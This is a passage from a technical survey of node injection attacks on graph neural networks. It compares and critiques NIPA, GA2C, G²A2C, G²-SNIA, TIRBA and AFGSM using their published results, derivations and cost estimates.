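They describe the poisoned graphs as very similar to the clean ones. This is fair for Pubmed, except that its number of triangles increases by 19%. It is less accurate for Citeseer, where the average path length falls by a fifth. One row of the original results also looks wrong. For Pubmed with 5% added nodes, the Gini coefficient, entropy and exponent all equal the clean values to four decimal places, although they differed at 1% and 2%. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

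None of the five statistics covers the features of the injected nodes, and those turned out to be the weak point.

### The features and the re-run

NIPA creates an injected node's features by adding noise with a variance of 1 to the graph's average features. On a graph with binary features, the result can't resemble the real features, although Sun and colleagues describe it as similar to them. A Citeseer paper has 3,703 features, each 0 or 1, and no paper has more than 54 ones, according to *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The length of a real feature vector (the square root of its summed squares) is therefore at most √54, or about 7, while the noise alone has a length of about √3,703, or 61. Unless something rescales the features before classification, an injected node's feature vector is more than eight times as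 long as any real paper's, and about half its entries are negative.

Tao and colleagues came to a similar view by experiment. NIPA's code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version for evasion, with one injected node and one edge per target. They rounded or rescaled the features, here averaged over a single class, so that they looked like the graph's real data. This version hardly raised the GCN's error rate:

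| Graph | Errors before the attack | Errors under the adapted NIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 8.15% | 10.54% |
| ogbn-products | 21.01% | 22.20% |
| Citeseer | 22.04% | 22.99% |

G-NIA, the researchers' own attack, reached 99.90% on Reddit. When one injected node had to mislead a group of three targets, NIPA did somewhat better on Reddit, raising the error rate from 3.89% to 13.96%. On Citeseer it lowered the error rate from 19.70% to 16.09%, so it helped the classifier.

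Tao and colleagues also ran their code in the original poisoning setting, and without rounding it reproduced the published damage. They concluded that NIPA's reported strength came from putting continuous features into a graph whose real features are discrete.

The evasion experiment is an unfair test of NIPA. The label that NIPA chooses no longer matters, and an attacker who can place only one edge, at or next to the target, has almost no choice of where to put it. The experiment therefore removes nearly everything NIPA learns and keeps the part it sets at random. It shows that NIPA is poorly suited to single-node evasion, a use that Sun and colleagues never claimed for it.

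The objection about features is stronger because it also applies in the original setting. However, Tao and colleagues give no figures for poisoning with rounded features, which would show how much of the damage remains after rounding. The objection also can't explain all of the original results. The random baseline apparently used the same noisy features and did less damage than NIPA on every graph, so the learned edges contributed something. The noise might explain why the GCN lost six to ten points even with random edges. The objection applies least to Pubmed, the only one of the three graphs whose real features are continuous.

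### Why NIPA does not scale

The largest graph in NIPA's experiments has 19,717 nodes. Splitting the action into three choices removes the worst of the growth in the number of possible actions, but the network that picks the other end of each edge still scores every node in the graph for each new edge. On Pubmed with 10% added nodes, one attack adds about 8,900 edges with 21,700 candidates each, or about 190 million scores. On the KDD Cup graph, 500 injected nodes with 44,000 edges would need about 29 billion scores. Training repeats this scoring over many attacks.

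Calculating the reward makes the attack slower. Taken literally, the formula of Sun and colleagues retrains the stand-in classifier on the poisoned graph after every added edge. They don't report running times, so it isn't clear how much they shortened this process.

Choosing features as well would make the problem much harder. A Q-network that scored whole feature vectors would have to consider every possible set of words, and Ju and colleagues calculate that there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 words from a list of 1,000. Tao and colleagues suggest that this is why NIPA does not optimize features.

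### GA2C: learning from the victim's answers

GA2C uses an actor-critic method to avoid scoring every option. The actor directly produces an action or the probabilities from which to draw one, and the critic predicts the total reward from the current state to the end of the attempt. The advantage is the reward the agent receives over that period minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 1.2 and the agent receives 2.0, the advantage is 0.8, and training makes the actions that led to that reward more likely. If the agent receives 0.5, the advantage is −0.7, and training makes those actions less likely.

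The attack works on one target at a time, after the victim has finished training. It has four steps:

1. A generator looks at the target and the nodes within two edges of it and produces the features of a new node. For binary features it uses a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which makes a yes-or-no choice behave like a smooth function so that the generator can learn from gradients of its own loss. A penalty keeps the number of words close to a set budget.
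2. An edge sampler, which sees the new features, draws one edge for the new node. It starts with a preference for the target's neighbours.
3. The attacker queries the victim and takes the increase in loss as the reward, with a bonus if the prediction flips.
4. The sampler draws further edges, and the generator further nodes, until the prediction flips or the budget runs out.

Features come before edges, and generating a node earns nothing until an edge connects it to the graph.

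This reward keeps the information that NIPA's discards. Apart from the discount and the bonus, the rewards for successive edges add up to the final loss minus the starting loss, so maximising them also maximises the damage. When Ju and colleagues used a reward based on accuracy instead, the GCN kept 71.3% accuracy with three injected nodes on Cora, compared with 57.1% under the loss-based reward. With a single target, an accuracy reward stays at zero until the prediction flips, so the agent learns nothing from earlier steps.

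The budget allowed one to three injected nodes per target, each with as many edges and words as an average real node. These are the GCN's accuracies on 1,000 test nodes. The other attacks used a surrogate model in place of the victim:

| Graph | Before the attack | NIPA, 3 nodes | Best other attack, 3 nodes | GA2C, 1 node | GA2C, 3 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 70.3% | 65.9% | 54.8% (AFGSM) | 62.6% | 51.8% |
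| Cora | 81.5% | 77.8% | 66.3% (AFGSM) | 70.8% | 57.1% |
| Pubmed | 79.0% | 74.0% | 57.2% (G-NIA) | 61.3% | 52.8% |

Ju and colleagues also gave NIPA the features that GA2C generates and kept NIPA's own edges. With the new features, the attack lowered accuracy to 71.4% on Cora, compared with 77.8% before, and to 68.2% on Pubmed, compared with 74.0%. Because only the features changed, this is clearer evidence for the complaint about NIPA's features than the re-run.

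GA2C outperforms AFGSM and G-NIA, but it has to query the victim model for every edge it tries, while the other attacks never contact the victim before the attack. Each attempt takes up to twelve queries, so trying every test node once can take 12,000. Training continued until 100 epochs had passed without improvement. If an epoch covers each test node once, those 100 epochs alone could take 1.2 million queries, though attempts that succeed early need fewer. A real service might well notice a stranger adding and removing accounts on that scale. Ju and colleagues name a different limitation, that the steps have to run one after another and can't make use of parallel computing.

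### G²A2C: one node, one edge, eight graphs

*Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced G²A2C, the successor to GA2C. G²A2C keeps the generator, edge sampler, critic and reward, and adds continuous features. The generator learns a mean and a spread for each continuous feature and draws values from a normal distribution, with a penalty for departing from the distribution of the real features. The edge sampler covers only the target's neighbourhood instead of the whole graph, as in GA2C.

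The main test allowed a single injected node with a single edge. The table shows the share of targets that the victim, described as a two-layer GCN, got wrong:

| Graph | Before the attack | NIPA | Best other attack | G²A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.4% | 18.6% | 29.5% | 36.3% |
| Citeseer | 21.1% | 21.1% | 44.2% | 49.4% |
| Amazon Computers | 24.4% | 25.0% | 39.9% | 42.2% |
| Amazon Photo | 17.8% | 17.8% | 32.5% | 33.6% |
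| ogbn-products | 24.3% | 25.9% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Reddit | 8.5% | 12.5% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| Pubmed | 21.9% | 21.9% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| Wiki-CS | 21.3% | 25.2% | 84.2% | 86.6% |

The first four graphs have binary features and the last four have continuous ones. The type of feature affects the success rate far more than the choice among the best attacks does. Injecting one node with one edge misleads the victim model on a third to a half of the targets when features are binary, and on 74% to 99% when they are continuous.

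Some of these comparisons are doubtful. In the transfer test of Tao and colleagues, a GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, misclassified 8.45% of the targets on Reddit before the attack, 12.54% under NIPA, 45.83% under AFGSM and 94.60% under G-NIA. Ju and colleagues report the same four figures, rounded to one decimal place, for a GCN. The corresponding figures for ogbn-products and Citeseer also match.

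The baselines on these three graphs appear to come from the GAT experiment. The Citeseer row supports this. A GCN trained on the standard split, which G²A2C's experiments are supposed to use, misclassifies about 30% of the test nodes, as in the GA2C paper, rather than 21%.

If so, the results on Reddit and ogbn-products compare G²A2C's attack on one model with G-NIA's attack on a different one. Against a GCN whose weights it knew, G-NIA had reached 99.90% and 98.76% on the same two graphs, slightly better than G²A2C. A surrogate GCN should be a close copy of a GCN victim, so G²A2C may not have a lead on these two graphs. The comparisons on the other five graphs don't have this problem.

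Ju and colleagues argue that attacks built on a surrogate weaken when the victim has a different architecture, and that G²A2C avoids this because it learns from the victim. They tested this by keeping a GCN as the surrogate and changing the victim. On Cora, switching the victim from a GCN to a GAT lowered the misclassification rate from 24.3% to 22.1% for G-NIA, from 29.5% to 28.3% for TDGIA, and from 36.3% to 33.4% for G²A2C. On Citeseer, the same switch raised TDGIA's rate from 44.2% to 52.1%. G²A2C caused more misclassification throughout, but the mismatch barely weakened the surrogate attacks, so this experiment gives little support to their explanation.

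### G²-SNIA: choosing the wrong label

G²-SNIA, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, has the harder goal of making the victim model give the target a label the attacker has chosen. The injected node always has a single edge, to the target, so the agent chooses only the node's features.

It adds the words one at a time, and a mask stops it from choosing the same word twice. This avoids choosing among all 10⁴¹ feature sets at once without needing a generator, much as NIPA avoided choosing among joint actions. The reward for each word is the change in the log-probability that the victim model assigns to the chosen label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that rewards of +1 and −1 are inefficient because rewards of varying size guide the agent better. They train with proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method that limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update.

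They compared it with two gradient attacks. AFGSM uses a surrogate model to pick all the words at once. GB-FGSM picks them one by one, and the version shown here has access to the victim's own weights. The figures are success rates averaged over all possible labels. GCNII is a GNN with many more layers than a GCN, and DBLP is another citation graph.

| Graph and victim | AFGSM with a surrogate | GB-FGSM with the victim's weights | G²-SNIA |
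|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 75.4% | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| Cora, GCNII | 47.3% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 78.2% | 81.7% | 81.5% |
| Citeseer, GCNII | 47.1% | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| DBLP, GCN | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| DBLP, GCNII | 68.9% | 72.2% | 73.0% |

This is better evidence than the G²A2C experiment that learning from the victim helps. G²-SNIA beats AFGSM by 0.3 to 3.3 points when the victim is a GCN, which resembles the surrogate, and by 4 to 15 points when it is a GCNII. Against the GCNII, it also does about as well as an attacker who has the victim's weights. The comparison also favoured the surrogate attacks, because their surrogates were trained on the same labelled nodes as the victim.

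The success rates are inflated, however, because they include targets that already had the chosen label before the attack. Averaged over all labels, these make up exactly one in seven targets on Cora, one in six on Citeseer and one in four on DBLP, regardless of the victim model.

The agent also needs many queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimate that on Citeseer it overtook the best baseline against a GCN after about 21 explorations per target and label, which they call minimal compared with the number of possible feature sets. But each exploration adds 54 words, and each word requires another query to the victim model. With their settings, that is about 1,100 queries per target and label, or 6.6 million for the 1,000 targets and six labels. The agent trained on the same 1,000 targets used to measure its success, so it isn't known how well it would do on new ones without further queries.

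### TIRBA and the return of continuous features

Zhao and Zhang continued this line of work in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), again objecting to attacks that depend on knowing the victim's architecture. The most recent attack in this line is TIRBA, from Lan and Yuan's *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026). It uses the same reward and the same kind of actor-critic training as G²A2C, with three changes.

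G²A2C generates features and then looks for edges, but Lan and Yuan argue that these decisions belong together. In TIRBA, the networks for features and edges exchange information before either one produces an output. TIRBA also finds the class that the victim model ranks second for the target, averages the features of the nodes in that class, and pushes the new node's features towards that average. Its critic receives the difference between the target and its original neighbours as an extra input.

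These are the misclassification rates for a GCN in the main comparison, where every attack used one injected node and one edge. Projected gradient descent (PGD) improves the injected node's features by repeatedly following a gradient.

| Graph | Before the attack | G²A2C | PGD | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.8% | 33.1% | 48.0% | 63.8% |
| Citeseer | 31.6% | 53.7% | 58.6% | 74.0% |
| Cora-ML | 21.5% | 35.2% | 52.4% | 58.9% |
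| Pubmed | 23.7% | 81.2% | 69.2% | 88.8% |

TIRBA performed best in all 16 combinations of four graphs and four victim models. PGD beat G²A2C in 10 of the 16, so learning by trial and error doesn't reliably beat following a gradient. Pubmed is a poor test, since injecting a random node was enough to raise the GCN's error rate from 23.7% to 62.8%.

Choosing features and edges jointly can't explain much of TIRBA's lead. The attack always connects the new node to the target first, so with a budget of one edge it has no edges left to choose. The hint about the second-ranked class is a more likely cause, since removing it weakened the attack more than removing either of the other changes.

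The features are another possible cause. G²A2C rounds an injected node's features to 0 or 1 on graphs like Cora. TIRBA, as Lan and Yuan describe it, leaves them between 0 and 1, so every one of Cora's 1,433 words is present to some degree. Their stated budget limits how many features can be above zero, but the training penalty limits only the sum of the values. This is a milder form of the problem Tao and colleagues found in NIPA, because the values stay within the range of the real data. Lan and Yuan report no run with rounded features, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point lead over G²A2C on Cora would remain.

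## Vicious-node injection with a linearised model

Reinforcement-learning attackers find good edges and features by trial and error. In 2020, Wang, Luo and colleagues instead calculated them using a formula for the linearised GCN. Their attack surrounds one target node with several new ones, which they call vicious nodes. They named it the Approximate Fast Gradient Sign Method (AFGSM) after the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack from image recognition.

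### The loss and the degree assumption

The linearised GCN gives the target v one score per class, taken from its row of Â²XW. The attacker wants the score of the correct class c₀ to fall below that of the highest-scoring wrong class c. For any node u, let g(u) be the gap between the two classes according to that node's own features:

g(u) = (XW)(u,c₀) − (XW)(u,c)

A positive gap supports the correct class and a negative gap supports the wrong one. The attack loss is a weighted sum of these gaps over the target and its surroundings:

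L = Σᵤ Â²(v,u) g(u)

Once L drops below zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

An injected node j adds its own gap to this sum and also changes the weights of the existing nodes through their degrees. For Nettack, Zügner and colleagues had worked out how to update every affected weight exactly, in a fixed number of steps. They also found gradients to be a poor guide, because the gradient for an edge often disagreed with the real effect of adding or removing it, sometimes in sign.

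Wang, Luo and colleagues get around this with an assumption. In a large graph, they argue, one new node changes the degrees of existing nodes so little that the attacker can ignore the change. Let e(u) be 1 if the new node connects to u and 0 otherwise. The normalised weight of that edge is ê(u) = e(u)/√(d̃ⱼd̃ᵤ), where d̃ is again a degree plus one, but for existing nodes it now stays at its value before the injection. Multiplying out Â² then gives

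L ≈ L_old + ê(v) Σᵤ ê(u) g(u) + ( Σᵤ Â(v,u) ê(u) + ê(v)/d̃ⱼ ) g(j)

L_old is the loss before the injection. The middle part covers the features of other nodes that the new node links to the target, which now reach the target in two steps. The last part covers the new node's own features, which reach the target directly or through shared neighbours.

The formula is linear in the new node's features, because g(j) is a sum over them. It is linear in the edges only once the attacker has decided whether the new node connects to the target, because the bridge multiplies the edge to the target by each of the other edges. Wang, Luo and colleagues say that it is linear in the edges too, which causes no trouble in the main experiments because the new node always connects to the target.

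With a linear loss, the gradient with respect to an edge equals the change in loss from adding that edge, which removes the problem that Zügner and colleagues found. The remaining error comes from the assumption about degrees.

### Choosing the features and the edges

As with Nettack, feature i changes the loss by the node's influence times the weight difference W(i,c₀) − W(i,c). The influence is positive and the same for every feature, so only the sign of the difference matters. AFGSM sets a feature to 1 if it has a larger weight for the wrong class than for the correct one, and to 0 otherwise. The attacker can therefore choose features before edges and never has to revise them.

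This rule usually selects far more features than a real node has. AFGSM then randomly samples as many of them as the average real node has, regardless of how strong each one is. For example, if three words have weight differences of −0.9, −0.6 and −0.05 and the node may have two, the best pair adds up to −1.5, but a random pair averages only −1.03. When Tao and colleagues adapted AFGSM for their own comparison, they took the features with the largest gradients instead, which may be one reason their version did more damage on Citeseer with one node than the original did with ten.

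For the edges, the gradient for connecting to node u is, apart from a positive factor shared by all nodes,

g(u)/√(d̃ⱼd̃ᵤ) + Ã(v,u) g(j)/d̃ᵤ

AFGSM connects the new node to the nodes with the smallest values, as many as its degree allows. A node gets a smaller value if its features support the wrong class, if it has few edges, or if it is a neighbour of the target, which gives the malicious features a second route to the target. Earlier injected nodes meet all three conditions, so AFGSM tends to link the injected nodes to one another.

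The whole attack has six steps:

1. Train the linearised GCN on the clean graph and keep its weights W.
2. Divide the edge budget at random among the nodes to be injected.
3. List the features that favour the wrong class.
4. For the next injected node, draw an average number of features from this list.
5. Calculate the edge gradients and connect the node where they are smallest.
6. Add the node to the graph, update the degrees and return to step 4 until the node budget runs out.

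### The rule on pairs of features

Step 4 has one restriction. Two features may appear together on an injected node only if at least one real node has both.

The rule replaces a stricter one from Nettack. Without any limit, Nettack tended to add odd words to papers in Cora-ML, such as "chemical" in a paper on probabilistic models. Zügner and colleagues therefore allowed a new word only if it often occurs with the words already in the paper. An injected node starts with no words, so Wang, Luo and colleagues check pairs of words instead.

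Checking word pairs is a weak test of whether a fake paper looks real. A paper with 20 words has 190 pairs, and each could come from a different real paper, so the rule allows combinations that no author would write. Very common words pass easily because they occur with almost every other word, whereas the Nettack test gave them little weight.

### Testing the degree assumption

How well the assumption holds depends on the degrees of the nodes that gain an edge, above all the target. Wang, Luo and colleagues justify it by the size of the graph, but the number of nodes does not appear in the calculation. If the target has one edge, its weight on itself in Â falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one injection, however large the graph is. If it has 50 edges, the weight falls only from 1/51 to 1/52.

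A large graph need not have a high average degree. The team counts an average of 4.1 edges per node in Cora and 4.5 in Pubmed, although Pubmed has eight times as many nodes. The assumption is about equally rough for both, and much safer for their Reddit sample, where the average is 70.

The table shows how large the error is in a simple case. The target and its neighbours all have a gap of +1, the neighbours have no other edges, and the injected node has a single edge, to the target. Influence is the injected node's weight in the target's score. The last two columns give the gap the injected node needs to flip the target.

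| Edges of the target | Influence, by the formula | Influence, exact | Gap needed, by the formula | Gap needed, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.340 | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.192 | −6.4 | −6.3 |
| 20 | 0.084 | 0.082 | −25.9 | −25.8 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −59.7 | −59.6 |

For a target with one edge, the formula overstates the injected node's influence by almost half. It also overstates the original nodes' weights, so most of the error cancels, and the gap needed to flip the target is off by only 8%.

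Assuming that degrees stay unchanged can still lead AFGSM to the wrong edge. Suppose the new node can bridge the target to a node with one edge and a gap of −1, or to a node with four edges and a gap of −1.5. With the old degrees, the first scores −1/√2 = −0.71 and the second −1.5/√5 = −0.67, so AFGSM picks the first. With the degrees after the injection, the scores are −0.58 and −0.61, so the second is better. The formula also ignores that an edge to one of the target's honest neighbours helps the attacker by raising that neighbour's degree, which weakens its support.

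AFGSM updates the graph after each injection, so the degree it uses for any node is off by at most one. Without these updates, errors would build up quickly. Ten injected nodes connected to a target of degree 1 raise its degree to 11 and lower its weight on itself from 1/2 to 1/12. With the updates, the tenth injection uses a weight of 1/11 instead of 1/12.

### Adapting the older attacks

For comparison, Wang, Luo and colleagues turned three modification attacks into injection attacks by letting them change only the new nodes. In these versions, Nettack starts with features copied from real nodes, FGSM sets features by the sign of their gradients, and Metattack uses the loss for a single target.

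They tried two ways of adding the nodes. In one-time injection, the attacker adds all ten nodes first and then optimises them together as if they had always been there. In sequential injection, the attacker finishes one node before adding the next. AFGSM has to work sequentially because its formula covers one new node. The figures are the accuracy of a GCN on the targets, so lower means a stronger attack:

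| Attack | Citeseer, one-time | Citeseer, sequential | Cora, one-time | Cora, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 24.8% | 25.2% | 32.4% | 31.6% |
| FGSM | 21.6% | 15.6% | 29.2% | 25.6% |
| Metattack | 10.4% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 24.8% |

Sequential injection helped FGSM, hurt Metattack and made little difference to Nettack. The team suggests that this is because sequential injection limits the edges of each node, which keeps an attack with simple gradients from putting too many on one node. Metattack uses second-order gradients, which account for retraining, so it can benefit from having no such limit. The team did not test this explanation.

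FGSM's gain from sequential injection is less certain than the table suggests. For one-time injection, the team tried connecting none, half or all of the new nodes to the target at the start, and reported that every attack did best with all of them connected. But their figures show that FGSM did better against a GCN with half connected, leaving 20.0% accuracy on Citeseer and 26.0% on Cora. Compared with that result, the gain on Cora almost disappears. When they transferred the attack to a GAT on Cora, FGSM left 31.6% accuracy with sequential injection and 25.2% with one-time injection, so sequential injection did worse.

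FGSM also beat Nettack, the reverse of the 2018 result for modification attacks. Wang, Luo and colleagues suspect that Nettack's search space is too small when the new nodes start with almost no edges.

### How well AFGSM works

The main experiments used 50 targets on each graph and allowed ten injected nodes and 20 edges per target. After each attack, the team retrained the victim model five times on the altered graph and averaged the results. The accuracies given here are for a GCN. Metattack could not handle the two larger graphs, DBLP and Pubmed.

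| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | DBLP | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 92.8% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Random | 77.2% | 86.8% | 71.2% | 84.8% |
| Nettack | 24.8% | 32.4% | 26.8% | 15.2% |
| FGSM | 15.6% | 25.6% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| AFGSM | 22.4% | 30.4% | 25.2% | 15.6% |
| FGSM-ada | 11.2% | 20.8% | 24.0% | 11.6% |
| AFGSM-ada | 10.4% | 21.2% | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| Metattack | 10.4% | 18.8% | – | – |

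Accuracy on the targets is below 100% even without an attack, although the surrogate had classified all of them correctly. The ten targets with the narrowest margins probably account for much of the shortfall, since retraining alone can change their predicted classes.

The random baseline does surprisingly well on DBLP, causing a drop of 17 points. Twenty edges scattered over 16,766 nodes would rarely come near a particular target, so the drop suggests that at least some of the random nodes were attached to the target.

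Wang, Luo and colleagues describe AFGSM as similar to FGSM, which is fair for DBLP. But accuracy after an AFGSM attack is higher than after FGSM by 7 points on Citeseer, 5 on Cora and 4 on Pubmed. The degree assumption may be part of the reason. AFGSM also picks all of a node's edges at once, while FGSM recomputes its gradients after each edge, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

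The adaptive versions, marked "ada", train a new surrogate after every injected node, so its weights stay closer to those of the retrained victim. AFGSM-ada also recalculates which features favour the wrong class. Retraining the surrogate lowers the victim's accuracy by a further 12 points on Citeseer and 9 on Cora, but only 4 on DBLP and 2 on Pubmed. The training set has about 210 nodes for Citeseer but 2,000 for Pubmed, and ten new nodes can probably shift a model more when it has few labelled examples.

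AFGSM-ada performs similarly to Metattack and FGSM-ada, and small differences between them mean little. Its lead over FGSM-ada on Citeseer, for example, is less than half a target. AFGSM-ada also stayed close to Metattack as the numbers of nodes and edges varied on Citeseer and Cora.

None of the other attacks could run on the Reddit sample of 149,177 nodes. AFGSM lowered a GCN's accuracy there from 86.0% to 57.2%, while random injection left it at 86.0%. The attacker changed only edges, because Reddit's features come preprocessed and the team considered manipulating them impractical. For each target, the attacker could add half as many nodes as the target had edges, and the same number of new edges as the target already had. For an average Reddit post, this means 35 nodes and 70 edges. The result shows that AFGSM can run on a graph of this size, but gives little evidence of how small an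 attack would succeed there.

### What the attack costs

The team compares how the number of calculation steps grows for each attack. In the table, n is the number of nodes in the graph, m the number of injected nodes, Δ the number of new edges, h the number of nodes within two edges of the target, and T the number of training steps. The last column is calculated for Pubmed with ten new nodes and 20 edges, assuming 50 nodes lie within two edges of the target. Both columns omit the work on features.

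| Attack | Growth | Steps on Pubmed |
|---|---|---|
| AFGSM | m × n | 0.2 million |
| Nettack | Δ × m × n × h | 200 million |
| FGSM | Δ × n² | 7.8 billion |
| Metattack | Δ × T × n² | 7.8 billion × T |

FGSM's computation scales with n², the number of possible edges in the whole graph, although the attacker can change only the edges of the new nodes. AFGSM's formula is in effect the same gradient, derived for a single new node with node degrees held constant.

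Measured running times follow the same order. On parts of DBLP with 1,000 to 15,000 nodes, AFGSM's running time stayed almost constant while the other methods' running times grew. Metattack took about 3,000 times as long as AFGSM and failed beyond 13,000 nodes. On Reddit samples, FGSM failed above 30,000 nodes on a machine with 128 GB of memory.

On very large graphs, training the model takes longer than the attack. Plain AFGSM trains its surrogate once for any number of targets. AFGSM-ada, the stronger version, retrains it for each injected node, or 500 times for 50 targets with ten nodes each. This gives up much of the speed that was the reason for the method. The team reports no AFGSM-ada result for Reddit.

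### Direct attacks, indirect attacks and edges alone

Wang, Luo and colleagues call an attack direct if the injected node connects to the target, and indirect if it may connect only to other nodes. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues had similarly distinguished direct attacks, which manipulate the target itself, from influencer attacks, which manipulate other nodes. Taken literally, the 2018 definition makes every node injection attack an influencer attack, because the attacker controls only the new nodes.

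The formula shows why indirect attacks are weaker. If the new node doesn't connect to the target, ê(v) is zero, which removes the bridge and the direct route for the new node's features. Only Σᵤ Â(v,u) ê(u) g(j) remains, which represents the features that pass through a shared neighbour. The edge gradient shrinks to g(j)/d̃ᵤ for the target's neighbours and zero for everyone else. The attacker's best choice is therefore to connect to whichever of the target's neighbours have the fewest edges.

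In the 2018 experiments, when Nettack could manipulate only five of the target's neighbours (an influencer attack), a GCN kept 67% accuracy on the chosen Cora targets and 62% on Citeseer, compared with 1% and 2% under the direct attack. Adding random edges to the target itself did slightly more damage, lowering accuracy to 61% and 60%. An influencer attack also needed knowledge of about 75% of Cora's nodes, while a direct attack did considerable harm with knowledge of 10%.

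In the edge-only variant, the attack has to rely mostly on the bridge. The features copied from random real nodes may well support the correct class, in which case they partly counteract the attack.

### Transfer to GAT and DeepWalk

The damage varied widely when the team tested the altered graphs on GAT and DeepWalk. DeepWalk ignores features and learns from random walks along the edges, so nodes that often appear in the same walks get similar representations.

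| Graph | GAT before | GAT after AFGSM | DeepWalk before | DeepWalk, random nodes | DeepWalk after AFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 80.4% | 19.2% | 73.6% | 64.8% | 53.2% |
| Cora | 78.8% | 40.4% | 84.0% | 72.8% | 58.0% |
| DBLP | 80.8% | 52.8% | 85.6% | 83.2% | 60.4% |
| Pubmed | 84.8% | 22.4% | 83.2% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Reddit | – | – | 96.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |

DeepWalk loses between 7 and 26 points, much less than a GCN. The injected features have no effect on it, and AFGSM chose the edges to attack the GCN. AFGSM-ada, which retrains the surrogate, did better than AFGSM against DeepWalk on Citeseer and Pubmed but worse on Cora and DBLP.

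DeepWalk is vulnerable to attacks that change a target's own edges. In 2018, Nettack used such changes to lower DeepWalk's accuracy on the chosen Cora-ML targets from 82% to 2%. The adapted Nettack, which could only inject nodes, left it at 65% on Cora. An injection attacker cannot remove the target's original edges, so many random walks still lead to its original neighbours.

### Later objections

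Tao and colleagues object that AFGSM is hard to apply to GNNs other than the GCN. Its formula does depend on Â², and a GAT has no such fixed matrix because its weights depend on the features. An attacker can still rely on transfer, but the results above show that this works unevenly. On Citeseer and Pubmed, the GAT lost over 60 points, nearly as much as the GCN, but on DBLP it lost 28 points, compared with 63 for the GCN.

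Their second objection is that AFGSM cannot handle continuous features. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, raise the same point and add that nodes with features of 0 and 1 are easy to spot in a graph where real features are continuous. The published algorithm does have this limitation, but its formula extends easily to continuous features. A linear function reaches its minimum at the ends of the permitted range, so the attacker sets each feature to its highest value if it favours the wrong class and to its lowest value if not. The resulting node has extreme values throughout, which a defender could notice, and this problem is harder to solve.

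Fang and colleagues also criticise injection attacks for giving all new nodes the same number of edges. The criticism doesn't quite fit AFGSM, which divides its edges at random. The cluster around the target seems more suspicious, because a Citeseer paper with three or four edges gains ten more, all from new papers.

Zou and colleagues point out that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested AFGSM only on weak models such as a plain GCN. The criticism is fair, since GAT and DeepWalk, which were also in the tests, were not built to resist attacks either.

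Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) say in *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* that AFGSM's approximate gradients do not explicitly explore the structure of the graph. In their test of attacks on the whole graph, AFGSM lowered the average accuracy of five models on Cora only from 83.4% to 79.7%, while their own attack lowered it to 75.1%. They adapted AFGSM by picking a random target for each injected node. With about 124 injected nodes and 1,988 test nodes, even a perfect success rate would lower accuracy by only about six points, plus any errors that spread to neighbours. The small drop mostly reflects the use of a single-target attack on the whole graph.

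Tao and colleagues' attack beat AFGSM by less than a point against a GCN on Citeseer, which has binary features, so AFGSM's closed-form solution was still competitive in the setting it was made for. AFGSM has since become less common as a baseline, and Lan and Yuan, for example, leave it out of their 2026 comparison.

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) also solves for the attack on a linearised GCN, as AFGSM does. It is an untargeted evasion attack in which the injected nodes have all-zero features, so they can act only as bridges between existing nodes. The change in the existing nodes' scores is S_v S_vᵀ XW, where S_v holds the normalised weights of the new edges. This is the bridge part of AFGSM's formula, applied to all existing nodes at once, and it also holds the old edge weights fixed.

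Kohli and Sikdar maximise the total size of the change in the model's scores for a given sum of squared edge weights. The best edge weights, S_v, are proportional to the dominant eigenvector of HHᵀ, where H = XW. This gives the most weight to the nodes that contribute most to the strongest common pattern in the scores. An attacker who doesn't know W can use the victim's outputs in place of H, which takes one query and no surrogate model. The new edges can have any weight, so the attack suits only systems that accept weighted edges. It also gives the attacker no control over which scores change, and a large change doesn't necessarily flip a prediction.

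## Attacks with a single injected node

AFGSM adds ten new nodes around each target, and NIPA increases the number of nodes in the graph by up to 10%. In 2021, Tao and colleagues objected that so many additions might be noticeable, and they tested how much damage a single new node could do. In their main experiment, the attacker adds one node with one edge for each target, after the victim model has finished training.

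A single injected node is better suited to attacking a model after training than during it. One node among thousands would barely change the weights of a model trained on it, but a node attached to the target enters directly into the sum that decides the target's class.

Limiting the injected node to one edge does little to weaken an attack on a GCN. Suppose the target has four neighbours, each with four edges. In the linearised GCN, an injected node attached only to the target has an influence of 0.19. If it also connects to one of the target's neighbours, its influence falls to 0.16, because the extra edge raises the injected node's degree and so lowers the weight of its edge to the target.

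### Altering one existing node

A year earlier, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who controls one node already in the graph, in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*. In this modification attack, the node keeps its edges, and the attacker changes some of its features to make the model misclassify a different node. On Cora and Citeseer, the attacker may change at most 1% of the features (14 words for Cora).

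A GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 80.5% to 71.5% when the attacker controlled a random node within reach of the target, and to 61.2% when the attacker controlled the target's neighbour with the fewest edges. In a separate attack, the attacker adds or removes one edge instead of changing features.

Finkelshtein and colleagues illustrate the threat with a malicious user who joins a social network, behaves normally, makes connections and only then publishes a harmful post. This user also starts with a new account, but its edges already exist when the attack begins. An injection attacker chooses both the edge and all the features of the new node, though the target or one of its neighbours has to accept the connection.

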